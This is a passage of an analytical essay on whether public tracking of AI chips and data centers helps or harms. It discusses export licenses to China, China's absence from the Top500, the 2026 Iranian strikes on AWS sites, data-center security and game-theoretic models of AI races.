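McGuire's next step relied more on assumptions. He calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Four Chinese companies could then each build a data center with 750,000 chips, nearly three times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest at the time. But by Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 was about twice the size of one of these hypothetical sites by the end of November 2026. Exports on that scale also probably didn't happen, given how many chips were stuck in Hong Kong.

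Export licenses are normally confidential, so for most of 2026 outsiders could only guess how many chips the Commerce Department had approved. In November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish the records. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the department had approved nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent had approval for 150,000, although unnamed sources had told reporters in May that each customer could buy up to 75,000.

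Mast's disclosure did not depend on the trackers, but their estimates help voters judge whether the number of licenses is large or small. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if nearly all the chips were H200s, the approvals came to about 879,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e from foreign companies before these orders. Washington had therefore approved nearly twice as much compute in six months as China had legally imported in the previous five years or so. The approvals also equal almost a third of all the compute ChinaTalk thought China could use.

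The committee's records show approvals, but it is unclear how many of the chips reached China. Outsiders also can't easily verify compliance with the rule that caps China's share at half of American shipments, because Nvidia doesn't report H200 sales separately.

### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations of international rules but hold back because they would also reveal how they got it. Once violators know how they were caught, they can change their behavior, and the source may never produce anything again. Carnegie and Carson propose an international organization that can analyze and act on secret evidence without circulating it. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they study this in nuclear weapons programs, using data on the intelligence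 that states passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The Megaspeed affair is an example of an intelligence source leaking. According to MeriTalk, CNN reported in November 2026 on American intelligence intercepts connected with the case. Anyone who had been in contact with the people involved could now suspect that American agencies had been listening, and could change how they communicate.

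Trackers have much less to lose than government agencies do by revealing their sources. Agencies have sources and methods that the public can't duplicate, as a 2022 Stanley Center paper on open-source analysis pointed out, while trackers mostly use material that anyone can obtain. Commercial satellites will keep flying over Horinger no matter what Epoch AI publishes about it. Documents are more vulnerable, because a local government that notices American analysts reading its construction notices can stop posting them, and then everyone loses the source. Epoch AI has anonymized Chinese clusters in some of its data, but if a tracker always hid its evidence, readers would have to take its numbers on trust.

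Publicity can backfire even when there is no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* describes a game with three states: an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. The violator decides whether to break a rule, and only the enforcer sees what happened. The enforcer, which may or may not be strong enough to make the violator stop, then chooses whether to reveal the violation. Afterwards, the onlooker decides whether to break the rule too. Publicity strengthens the rule if the enforcer can force the violator to back down, but otherwise the onlooker mainly learns that someone got away with breaking it.

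The paper gives two reasons why the onlooker might do the same. The onlooker may conclude that violations are common and that it would lose little respect by breaking the rule, or it may feel threatened by the violator and want to defend itself. The paper's review of declassified American documents found that US leaders concealed other states' nuclear violations when they thought a program could not be reversed and would lead others to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew.

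If Washington followed the same logic with chips, it would publicize the dealers it can punish and keep quiet about the total amount smuggled, since it can't recover chips already running in China. But it can't keep the total quiet if public trackers publish estimates of it. ChinaTalk's conclusion that China had probably smuggled in about as much compute as it had legally imported could encourage a hesitant dealer, because it implies that many shipments get through.

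The analogy is loose, though, because dealers care more about making money and avoiding prison than about international standing, and those already in the trade know that smuggling is possible. Carnegie and Carson also warn that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in enforcement. If the executive branch alone decided which failures to make public, Congress would have a hard time judging whether the controls worked.

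### How China left the Top500 and came back

China's supercomputers provide a test of whether publicity makes a country hide its machines. The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993. It isn't strictly public tracking, because owners run the tests and submit the results themselves. But an owner who wants to hide a machine only has to stop submitting, so the list is a good place to look for secrecy.

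For years, China willingly took part in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. It first reached the top in 2010, and its machines led again from 2013 to 2017. In November 2019, it had 228 systems on the list and the United States had 117, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025).

In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added seven of the organizations behind these machines to its Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell them. It said they had helped build supercomputers for the Chinese military. The seven include the chip designer Phytium and the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

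In 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the Top500 submissions anonymously told the South China Morning Post that they had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Global Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Communist Party, similarly wrote that companies that did well in the ranking might end up on an American blacklist. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the end of submissions to 2023, so some owners may have kept submitting after others stopped.

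| Edition of the list | Chinese systems | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 228 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Mid-2022 | 173 | South China Morning Post |
| June 2023 | 134 | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2024 | 63 | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2025 | 40 | Elektroniktidningen |
| November 2026 | 18 | Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) |

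The later figures could fall even if China kept its machines running, because the list has only 500 places. Old computers drop out as faster ones arrive, and China was adding almost none.

In 2023 Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, returned from a workshop in Beijing and said that China might already have three exascale machines, which can perform at least 10^18 operations per second. Ling's article *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* quotes him as saying that specialists had a general idea of these machines from published research papers. Dongarra speculated that China kept them off the list because holding first place might provoke more American restrictions. Asia Financial reports a similar comment he made to the Wall Street Journal.

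The official Chinese ranking for 2024 left these machines out too. The fastest computer in that Top 100 reached 488 petaflops, about half an exaflop, and the list had no new systems. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* puts the combined performance of all hundred at 1.406 exaflops. Tianhe-3, one of the missing machines, can sustain about 1.3 exaflops, according to an outside expert quoted by Data Center Dynamics. If he is right, it was nearly as powerful as all the listed computers combined. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody has confirmed Dongarra's account. The ranking also identified the owners of four of its top five machines only as "server provider" and described their chips in general terms.

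Then, in June 2026, China returned in first place with a new machine, LineShine. It reached 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% ahead of the American machine in second place, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, one of the seven organizations that the United States had put on the Entity List in 2021. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) details the number of cores, memory, network and power use, but notes that the exact processor model, manufacturing process and manufacturer "are not stated".

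Experts interviewed by Reuters thought that China wanted recognition for its chip design. One of them, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, said that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless. LineShine is weak evidence that they are. Its theoretical peak is 40.2 × 10^18 eight-bit operations per second, or about 20,000 H100e. This is about a quarter of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger and less than 2% of its estimate for Colossus 2. The Top500 ranks computers by the more precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and most of the companies with the largest AI clusters don't enter it.

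### Was it the publicity or the sanctions?

Publicity alone can't explain why China withdrew. The Top500 published the same kind of information for decades, and China competed to be on it. Then the United States began to restrict the organizations behind the machines. If the anonymous scientist, Global Times and Dongarra are right about the motive, sanctions were the main cause, and publication mattered because it could draw Washington's attention to the next target. That is still an indirect downside of publication, but it would be much smaller without the sanctions.

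The evidence about motive is thin, since it consists of one unnamed source, a newspaper commentary and an informed guess. Operators can also have more ordinary reasons for not disclosing their systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google aren't worried about being put on the Entity List, and they don't usually enter the Top500 either.

LineShine's return fits the sanctions explanation fairly well. The Shenzhen center was already under restrictions, so it had less to lose from publicity. The chip manufacturer might have a lot to lose, and the center did not name it. A second new Chinese system fits the explanation less well. China Telecom entered a machine on the November 2026 list and named Hygon and MetaX as the makers of its chips, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Perhaps China Telecom named them because it sells cloud services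 and wants customers to know what they are renting.

The Chinese government also continues to announce national totals, such as its official figure for AI compute at the end of 2025. These totals let it boast about its capacity without identifying a company or building that the US could blacklist. They are also nearly useless for enforcing export controls, because they don't show how many of the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei, or who imported them.

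This suggests that trackers are most likely to lose their Chinese sources when they name suppliers and buyers, and least likely when they estimate totals. Unfortunately, names are also what investigators and honest sellers need most. We can't tell from the Top500 how far this pattern holds for company registries or procurement notices, whose publishers have other reasons to publish and can't always choose to stop.

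## Do published locations make data centers easier to attack?

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Critics of public tracking say it exposes data centers to attack, so it matters how Iran found these buildings and why it chose them.

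Amazon confirmed that Iranian drone strikes on its data centers caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*, reported that the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and affected one in Bahrain. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages, though the disruption seems to have stayed within the Middle East.

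The damage lasted much longer than a normal outage. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that customers in both countries had permanently lost data. Some of the damage in Bahrain may date from a later attack. On July 21, according to Euronews (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles.

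### How Iran chose its targets

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that AWS declined to comment on this claim. The American military does use AWS, for example to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. But Fars's explanation is a little odd, because Bahrain is the one site the drones apparently didn't hit directly. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear whether that strike was a near miss.

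In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, consider it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. They suggest that Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, send a message to supporters of the American military, or disrupt daily life. For any of these purposes, Iran needed only a large building it knew belonged to an American company.

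Amazon names its cloud regions but publishes little about where its buildings are, and it doesn't usually disclose even how many data centers it has. Epoch AI's database is an unlikely source for these addresses, because it concentrates on AI sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Amazon had opened both Gulf regions by then. Commercial directories are a more plausible source because they also cover ordinary cloud sites. However, neither the Associated Press nor Kahn, RUSI or Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) links the targeting to a directory or to any other public data. Iran may still have used such data, since it would be unlikely to announce it. But RUSI notes that Iran also struck other targets in the Gulf with fairly high precision, and it presumably located those without a data-center directory.

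After the strikes, Iran began publishing its own lists. Desmarais (2026) reported that Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, had named about 30 locations across the Middle East as "new targets". The locations belonged to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia. RUSI says they included offices, whose addresses companies generally publish themselves.

One Iranian threat referred to a public map. On April 3, the Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. According to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the video shows what looks like empty desert on Google Maps, followed by footage of the campus and the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."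 The Guards were boasting that they could find a site the public map didn't show, though Google's picture may have been old, and propaganda is poor evidence of how good Iran's intelligence is. The campus was already famous, since it was one of the projects connected with President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025.

Iran also claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai that week. Dubai's media office first called the claim "fake news", then said a day later that the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

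Public satellite images helped outsiders check Iran's claim that its missiles had hit two Amazon data centers in Bahrain. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Iran released sharp images of the damage, and Bloomberg compared them with less detailed ones from the European Space Agency. Iran learned little from the European images because it already had better ones.

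### The WikiLeaks list and the Virginia plot

In October 2018 WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document with the addresses of more than a hundred data centers. Amazon had mostly kept these locations secret or hidden them behind other company names, according to the trade publication DCD. Data Center Knowledge counted 38 buildings in Northern Virginia and 78 elsewhere. The data were three years old, and nobody outside Amazon could say how accurate they were. The document listed no sites in the Gulf, where Amazon opened its first region in 2019, so nobody can have used it to plan the 2026 strikes there.

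Besides addresses, the document contained contact names, phone numbers, email addresses and special notes about each site, according to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*. An intruder would probably find these more useful than the address, and a satellite image wouldn't show any of them.

A 2021 plot gives some idea of how useful a list of addresses is to an individual attacker. Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he sent an FBI source a list of potential targets in late February and later showed the source a hand-drawn map of the building he had chosen. The Daily Dot reports that the list included addresses. The Justice Department doesn't say where he got them. They may have come from the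 WikiLeaks document, which covered Northern Virginia, or from a directory. He also ordered a map of Virginia, according to the criminal complaint cited by Washingtonian (2021).

Pendley didn't have explosives or an accomplice he could trust. He had posted about his "little experiment" on a militia website, the FBI heard about it, and his supplier was an undercover FBI employee who gave him inert devices. Having to find the addresses himself might have delayed him by a few days. But this is a single case, and plotters who post about their plans online are easier to catch than those who don't, so we can't infer from it how much addresses help a more careful attacker.

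Pendley also badly misunderstood his target. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and to hit servers used by the FBI and CIA. AWS does a lot of work for both agencies, but DCD points out that it spreads this work over several redundant facilities. A few months earlier, some users of the social network Parler had threatened to bomb AWS data centers because Amazon had stopped hosting it. Pendley and these users were angry about whom Amazon did or didn't serve, which they could have learned from the news.

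### What each attacker would learn

A state learns almost nothing new from a published address, because large data centers are hard to hide and satellite images are cheap. An armed group backed by a state can ask its sponsor for locations, but a group without a sponsor might rely more on what it finds online.

States know much less about what happens inside data centers. According to RUSI, militaries can't reliably tell whether a large commercial data center serves the enemy, because cloud companies don't publish client lists and can move a client's work between sites. Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a data center can legally be targeted if it is used solely or primarily for military applications. The Intercept also reports that Amazon doesn't disclose the locations of its data centers for the Pentagon's exclusive use, although Microsoft and Oracle name the cities or states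 of theirs.

So it seems that naming a tenant could help a hostile state more than giving an address. Trackers name tenants where they can, but for the big AI campuses, companies have usually announced those tenants already. A tracker could help a hostile state more by revealing that an anonymous warehouse held the Pentagon's servers, even if the warehouse's address had been in a directory for years.

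Individuals have no satellites or spies, so they depend more on public data. But they can also find a data center by reading the permit or the local newspaper, or by driving past the site. Large data centers have become controversial in many American communities, as Brookings notes, and people who are angry about one nearby already know where it is. A tracker would be more useful for choosing a distant target, since a ranking of the largest sites shows which ones are important. Even that advantage is small, because the largest sites are also in the news.

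Keeping locations secret would also leave some defenders uninformed. RUSI found that most states don't know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud data centers, or where those data centers are. Without that knowledge, a government can't easily protect or back up the data centers its hospitals rely on.

### Addresses and inside knowledge

A published address can help an attacker reach a data center, but not get past its fence. Internal layouts, guards' routines and details of particular equipment are more dangerous to publish, and outsiders have fewer ways of finding them. A tracker's labelled satellite image is somewhere in between. The labels help a layman identify the equipment outside the building, though a military engineer would recognize it without them.

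*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) shows how researchers can separate the two. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, interviewed over 100 specialists. In November 2024, they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. One of the operators estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which the brothers valued at $2 billion. The site's security lead thought recovery would take at least six months.

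The brothers published the warning but blacked out the methods and the component, and randomized the length of the redactions. They write that they were "specifically asked" not to go into too much detail. Perrigo reported in TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that, according to the brothers, the unredacted study had circulated inside the White House before the public release.

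The redactions prevent readers from checking an estimate that rests on two people's judgment. Readers also can't check the brothers' account to TIME of an attempted attack that they said could have taken a data center offline for months. But readers can understand that security is poor without knowing the method, which only the people who can fix the problem need. According to the study, simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive forms of the attack, and security measures mostly follow from contracts with a data center's users. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers.

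The special forces operators found these weaknesses by drawing on their experience and walking around inside. According to the study, Chinese manufacturers also make many of the components, so China may know more about the equipment in an American data center than any outside tracker does.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that data centers that are easy to attack can keep the peace. They expect that a state with far more capable AI than any other could dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. Since every government can foresee this, none should try to build such an AI.

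They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centers far from cities, making clear in advance how each side would escalate, and making data centers more transparent to rivals.

For the threat of attack to deter a project, a rival has to know that the project exists and roughly how close it is to success, and has to be able to stop it in time. The project's owner also has to believe all of this. Published locations help a rival learn about a project only if the rival didn't already have them. If Chinese satellites have photographed every gigawatt campus in America, a public map neither helps China attack them nor does much for deterrence. Defenders of public tracking therefore can't easily claim both that it tells states nothing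 new and that it deters them. A public map might still remove doubt about who knows what, because an owner who has seen a detailed page about its own site can't keep hoping that nobody has noticed it.

A more serious difficulty is knowing when a project has gone too far. There is no agreed threshold, and compute is a poor guide because outsiders can't see what a campus is being used for, and a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run, as GPT-5 showed. A state that decided whether to attack based on the number of chips might bomb a harmless data center or miss an efficient project in an ordinary commercial building. It could also act too late, after the finished model had been copied elsewhere.

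The strikes in the Gulf suggest that sabotage might not stop a project. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions, and a developer with several campuses might shift its work between them, although a huge training cluster is harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers. But the damaged sites were out of service for more than six months, which could be a long delay in a close race. Iran's reasons also had little to do with AI dominance, and it threatened Stargate UAE to protect power plants. In a war, the owner of a damaged data center may not be able to tell whether the attacker wanted to stop an AI project or just to hurt the country, and so may not learn which projects to avoid.

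Then there is the temptation to strike early. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival achieved dominance, and that sabotage costs 5, including the expected retaliation. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the project will succeed if left alone, and an 80% chance that sabotage would work. If it strikes now, it can expect to gain

0.1 × 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 3

If it can wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous, and then strike only if it is, it gains

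0.1 × (0.8 × 100 − 5) = 7.5

Waiting is clearly better, and there is a 90% chance that the state never attacks. But suppose the rival is moving its chips into bunkers, so that sabotage would have only a 20% chance of working later. The gain from waiting falls to 0.1 × (0.2 × 100 − 5) = 1.5, so the state does better to strike now, even though the project would probably have failed anyway.

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates a tension between Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal and the Harris brothers' advice. The brothers want American data centers to be much harder to attack, which in this example gives a rival a reason to strike before the bunkers are finished. They also want any attack to be traceable, so that the attacker can expect retaliation, which discourages a strike. If the rival expected sabotage to set it back 10 units instead of 5, an immediate strike would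 leave it 2 units worse off overall, and it would do better to wait even with the bunkers on the way. It would therefore be safer to get better at identifying attackers before starting on the bunkers.

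## In theory, does seeing a rival's capacity make a race more dangerous?

A rival that learns of a huge data center is much more likely to build its own than to bomb it. Critics of public tracking also worry about this response, since published figures give people a reason to argue that their side is falling behind. Defenders reply that a country that can see its rival's capacity doesn't have to assume the worst. Both effects are plausible, and several economists and political scientists have modeled races mathematically to work out when each dominates.

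The worry is an example of the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to feel safe make the other feel less safe. Suppose two states would both prefer that nobody builds a dangerous kind of AI. Each buys extra chips anyway, in case the other goes ahead. Neither can tell whether the other's purchase is a precaution or a bid for dominance, so each buys more, and each purchase seems to confirm the other's fears. They end up in a race neither wanted. Chips are especially likely to cause this problem because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a military model.

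Published figures could make the dilemma worse by revealing a buildup that a rival hadn't noticed, or ease it by correcting an exaggerated fear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis for the idea that states tend to be too pessimistic about the intent behind a rival's arms buildup. A chip count can show that a buildup is smaller than feared, but not what the chips are for.

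Companies face a version of the same problem. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper on races by two economists, opens with this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies could slow down without giving up anything they wanted, as long as each could count on the other to slow down too.

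### Two teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

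A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In each case, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They conclude that the danger increases as teams know more about each other and themselves.

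The case with two teams and full information is simple enough to work out by hand. The follower can win only by giving up more safety than the leader does, and the difference has to be larger than the leader's lead. So if the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win with a safety level just below *s* − lead, and winning is then worth almost exactly that much to it. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × *s*. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

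*s* − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × *s*

which is the same as *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

This agrees with the formula in Armstrong and colleagues, and Bova and colleagues restate it in the same form.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost, so the leader can't take the extra precautions without risking its lead. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.5 to win and would gain nothing by doing so.

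So in this model, seeing a rival's capability makes a close race more dangerous and a race with a large lead safer. When two teams each know only their own capability, each chooses safety equal to its capability ÷ (1 + enmity), again up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose 0.6, whatever its rival's capability. If it could see its rival's capability, its safety would fall to 0.2 against a rival at 0.8 and rise to 1 against a rival at 0.4.

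Whether publication helps on average depends on how often races are close and how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The table shows the overall chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team relatively little.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
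|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Most of the increase in danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Public tracking has little effect on that, since a company knows more about itself than any tracker does. The effect of publication is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from an increase in risk of about 8 percentage points to a decrease of about 14. Armstrong and colleagues write in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, although in the abstract they say only that more information means more danger.

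In the model, publicity is also more dangerous when more teams compete, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, going from two teams to five raises the full-information risk from 42% to 67%. Reducing enmity makes any visible lead safer. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by all competitors to give part of the winner's profits to good causes. If they pledged half, and valued the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Even with capabilities fully public, a lead of 0.2 would then support a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

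### What changes if luck matters

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. A trailing team can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety just enough, which gives it a strong incentive to do so. Real research is usually less predictable, because a team that is slightly behind sometimes gets lucky and wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. The chance that a state wins is

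exp(*m* × own score) ÷ [exp(*m* × own score) + exp(*m* × rival's score)]

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is higher by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, as in Armstrong's model.

Their main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety. The calming effect is larger in most cases. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager describe the exception more fully in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023): publicity increases the risk only when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

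We can see why it takes both conditions by looking at two equally capable states that can see each other. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x* × *m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth enmity × safety to it. But it had a 50% chance of winning anyway, and if it wins it now faces *x* more risk of disaster. These effects balance when

safety = 2 ÷ (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

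With an enmity of 0.5, two states that can see they are tied would choose complete safety if *m* were 4 and a safety of 0.2 if *m* were 20. In Armstrong's model, states that can see they are tied always choose zero safety, because a tiny cut in safety is enough to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and much less so when researchers must search through a wide range of ideas. AI development involves some of both. Training a larger version of a known model looks like iteration, and if AI progress consisted only of that, publishing compute figures would be worrying in a hostile race. But if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a small difference in compute wouldn't do much to decide the winner, and publishing the figures would probably help.

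The danger of a close race may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a 2021 version of this model, a larger gap means more risk if the states are bitter enemies. Publishing evidence of a large American lead might therefore calm China if it merely wanted to keep up, but not if it regarded American dominance as intolerable.

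### Seeing a rival stop

In Armstrong's model and Emery-Xu's, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology continuously, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

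Fudenberg and Koh begin with perfect transparency, in which each firm sees at once when the other stops. They show that both firms will then stop by the time that

growth rate of profits from continuing alone ≤ disaster rate

For example, if continuing alone would increase a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year, then once the disaster rate passes 50% a year, a firm whose rival has stopped would want to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and follow. Since both would rather stop together than keep racing, the race can't continue past that point.

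Competition still takes the technology further than a monopolist would, but sometimes not by much. In one of the paper's examples, firms use better technology to cut production costs. A monopolist would stop at a technology level of 0.511, while competing firms would stop at or before 0.588, which is at most about 15% further.

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first now has a bad time until the news arrives. Its own technology is frozen, its rival keeps taking its customers, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is too long, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until the disaster happens, although there are also equilibria in which they stop. In the simplest version of the model, with constant rates, racing forever stops being an equilibrium once

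average delay < (disaster rate − own gain + rival's harm) ÷ (discount rate × own gain)

The paper uses a disaster rate of 1, an own gain of 0.5 (the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits), a rival's harm of 0.25 (the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them) and a discount rate of 0.1. If these are rates per year, the longest tolerable delay is 15 years, so almost any monitoring would be good enough. But a disaster rate of 1 means that a firm expects to survive only about a year of racing, which gives it a very strong reason to stop. The discount rate is also lower than the paper's assumptions allow, so the numbers are best treated as an illustration of the formulas.

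Even with good monitoring, the firms may not stop immediately. Each would like the other to stop first, so they can end up waiting each other out in a short war of attrition. Faster detection shortens the wait because a firm gains less by holding out. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### What if the rival might never stop?

All of this assumes each firm is sure the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a "crazy" rival, one that will never stop whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

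With the same rates and an average delay of two years, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At 50% trust, for example, the probability is at most 4%.

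These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that a firm loses little by stopping alone. A less dangerous technology can require more trust. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is below about 38%.

Transparency can also make things worse when there is little trust. Suppose the firms plan to stop together on a certain date. A suspicious firm might prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. It runs the risk of disaster while it waits, so waiting is more attractive if transparency lets it confirm within months rather than years. But if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

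In the paper's example with trust of about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than about seven months, because the other firm would follow so quickly. So a monitoring system that cut the delay from three years to one year could destroy the only chance of stopping, while one that cut it to three months would help. Shortening the delay can do this harm only within a narrow range of trust, but bitter rivals might well be in that range. If trust is below about 5%, even instant detection doesn't help.

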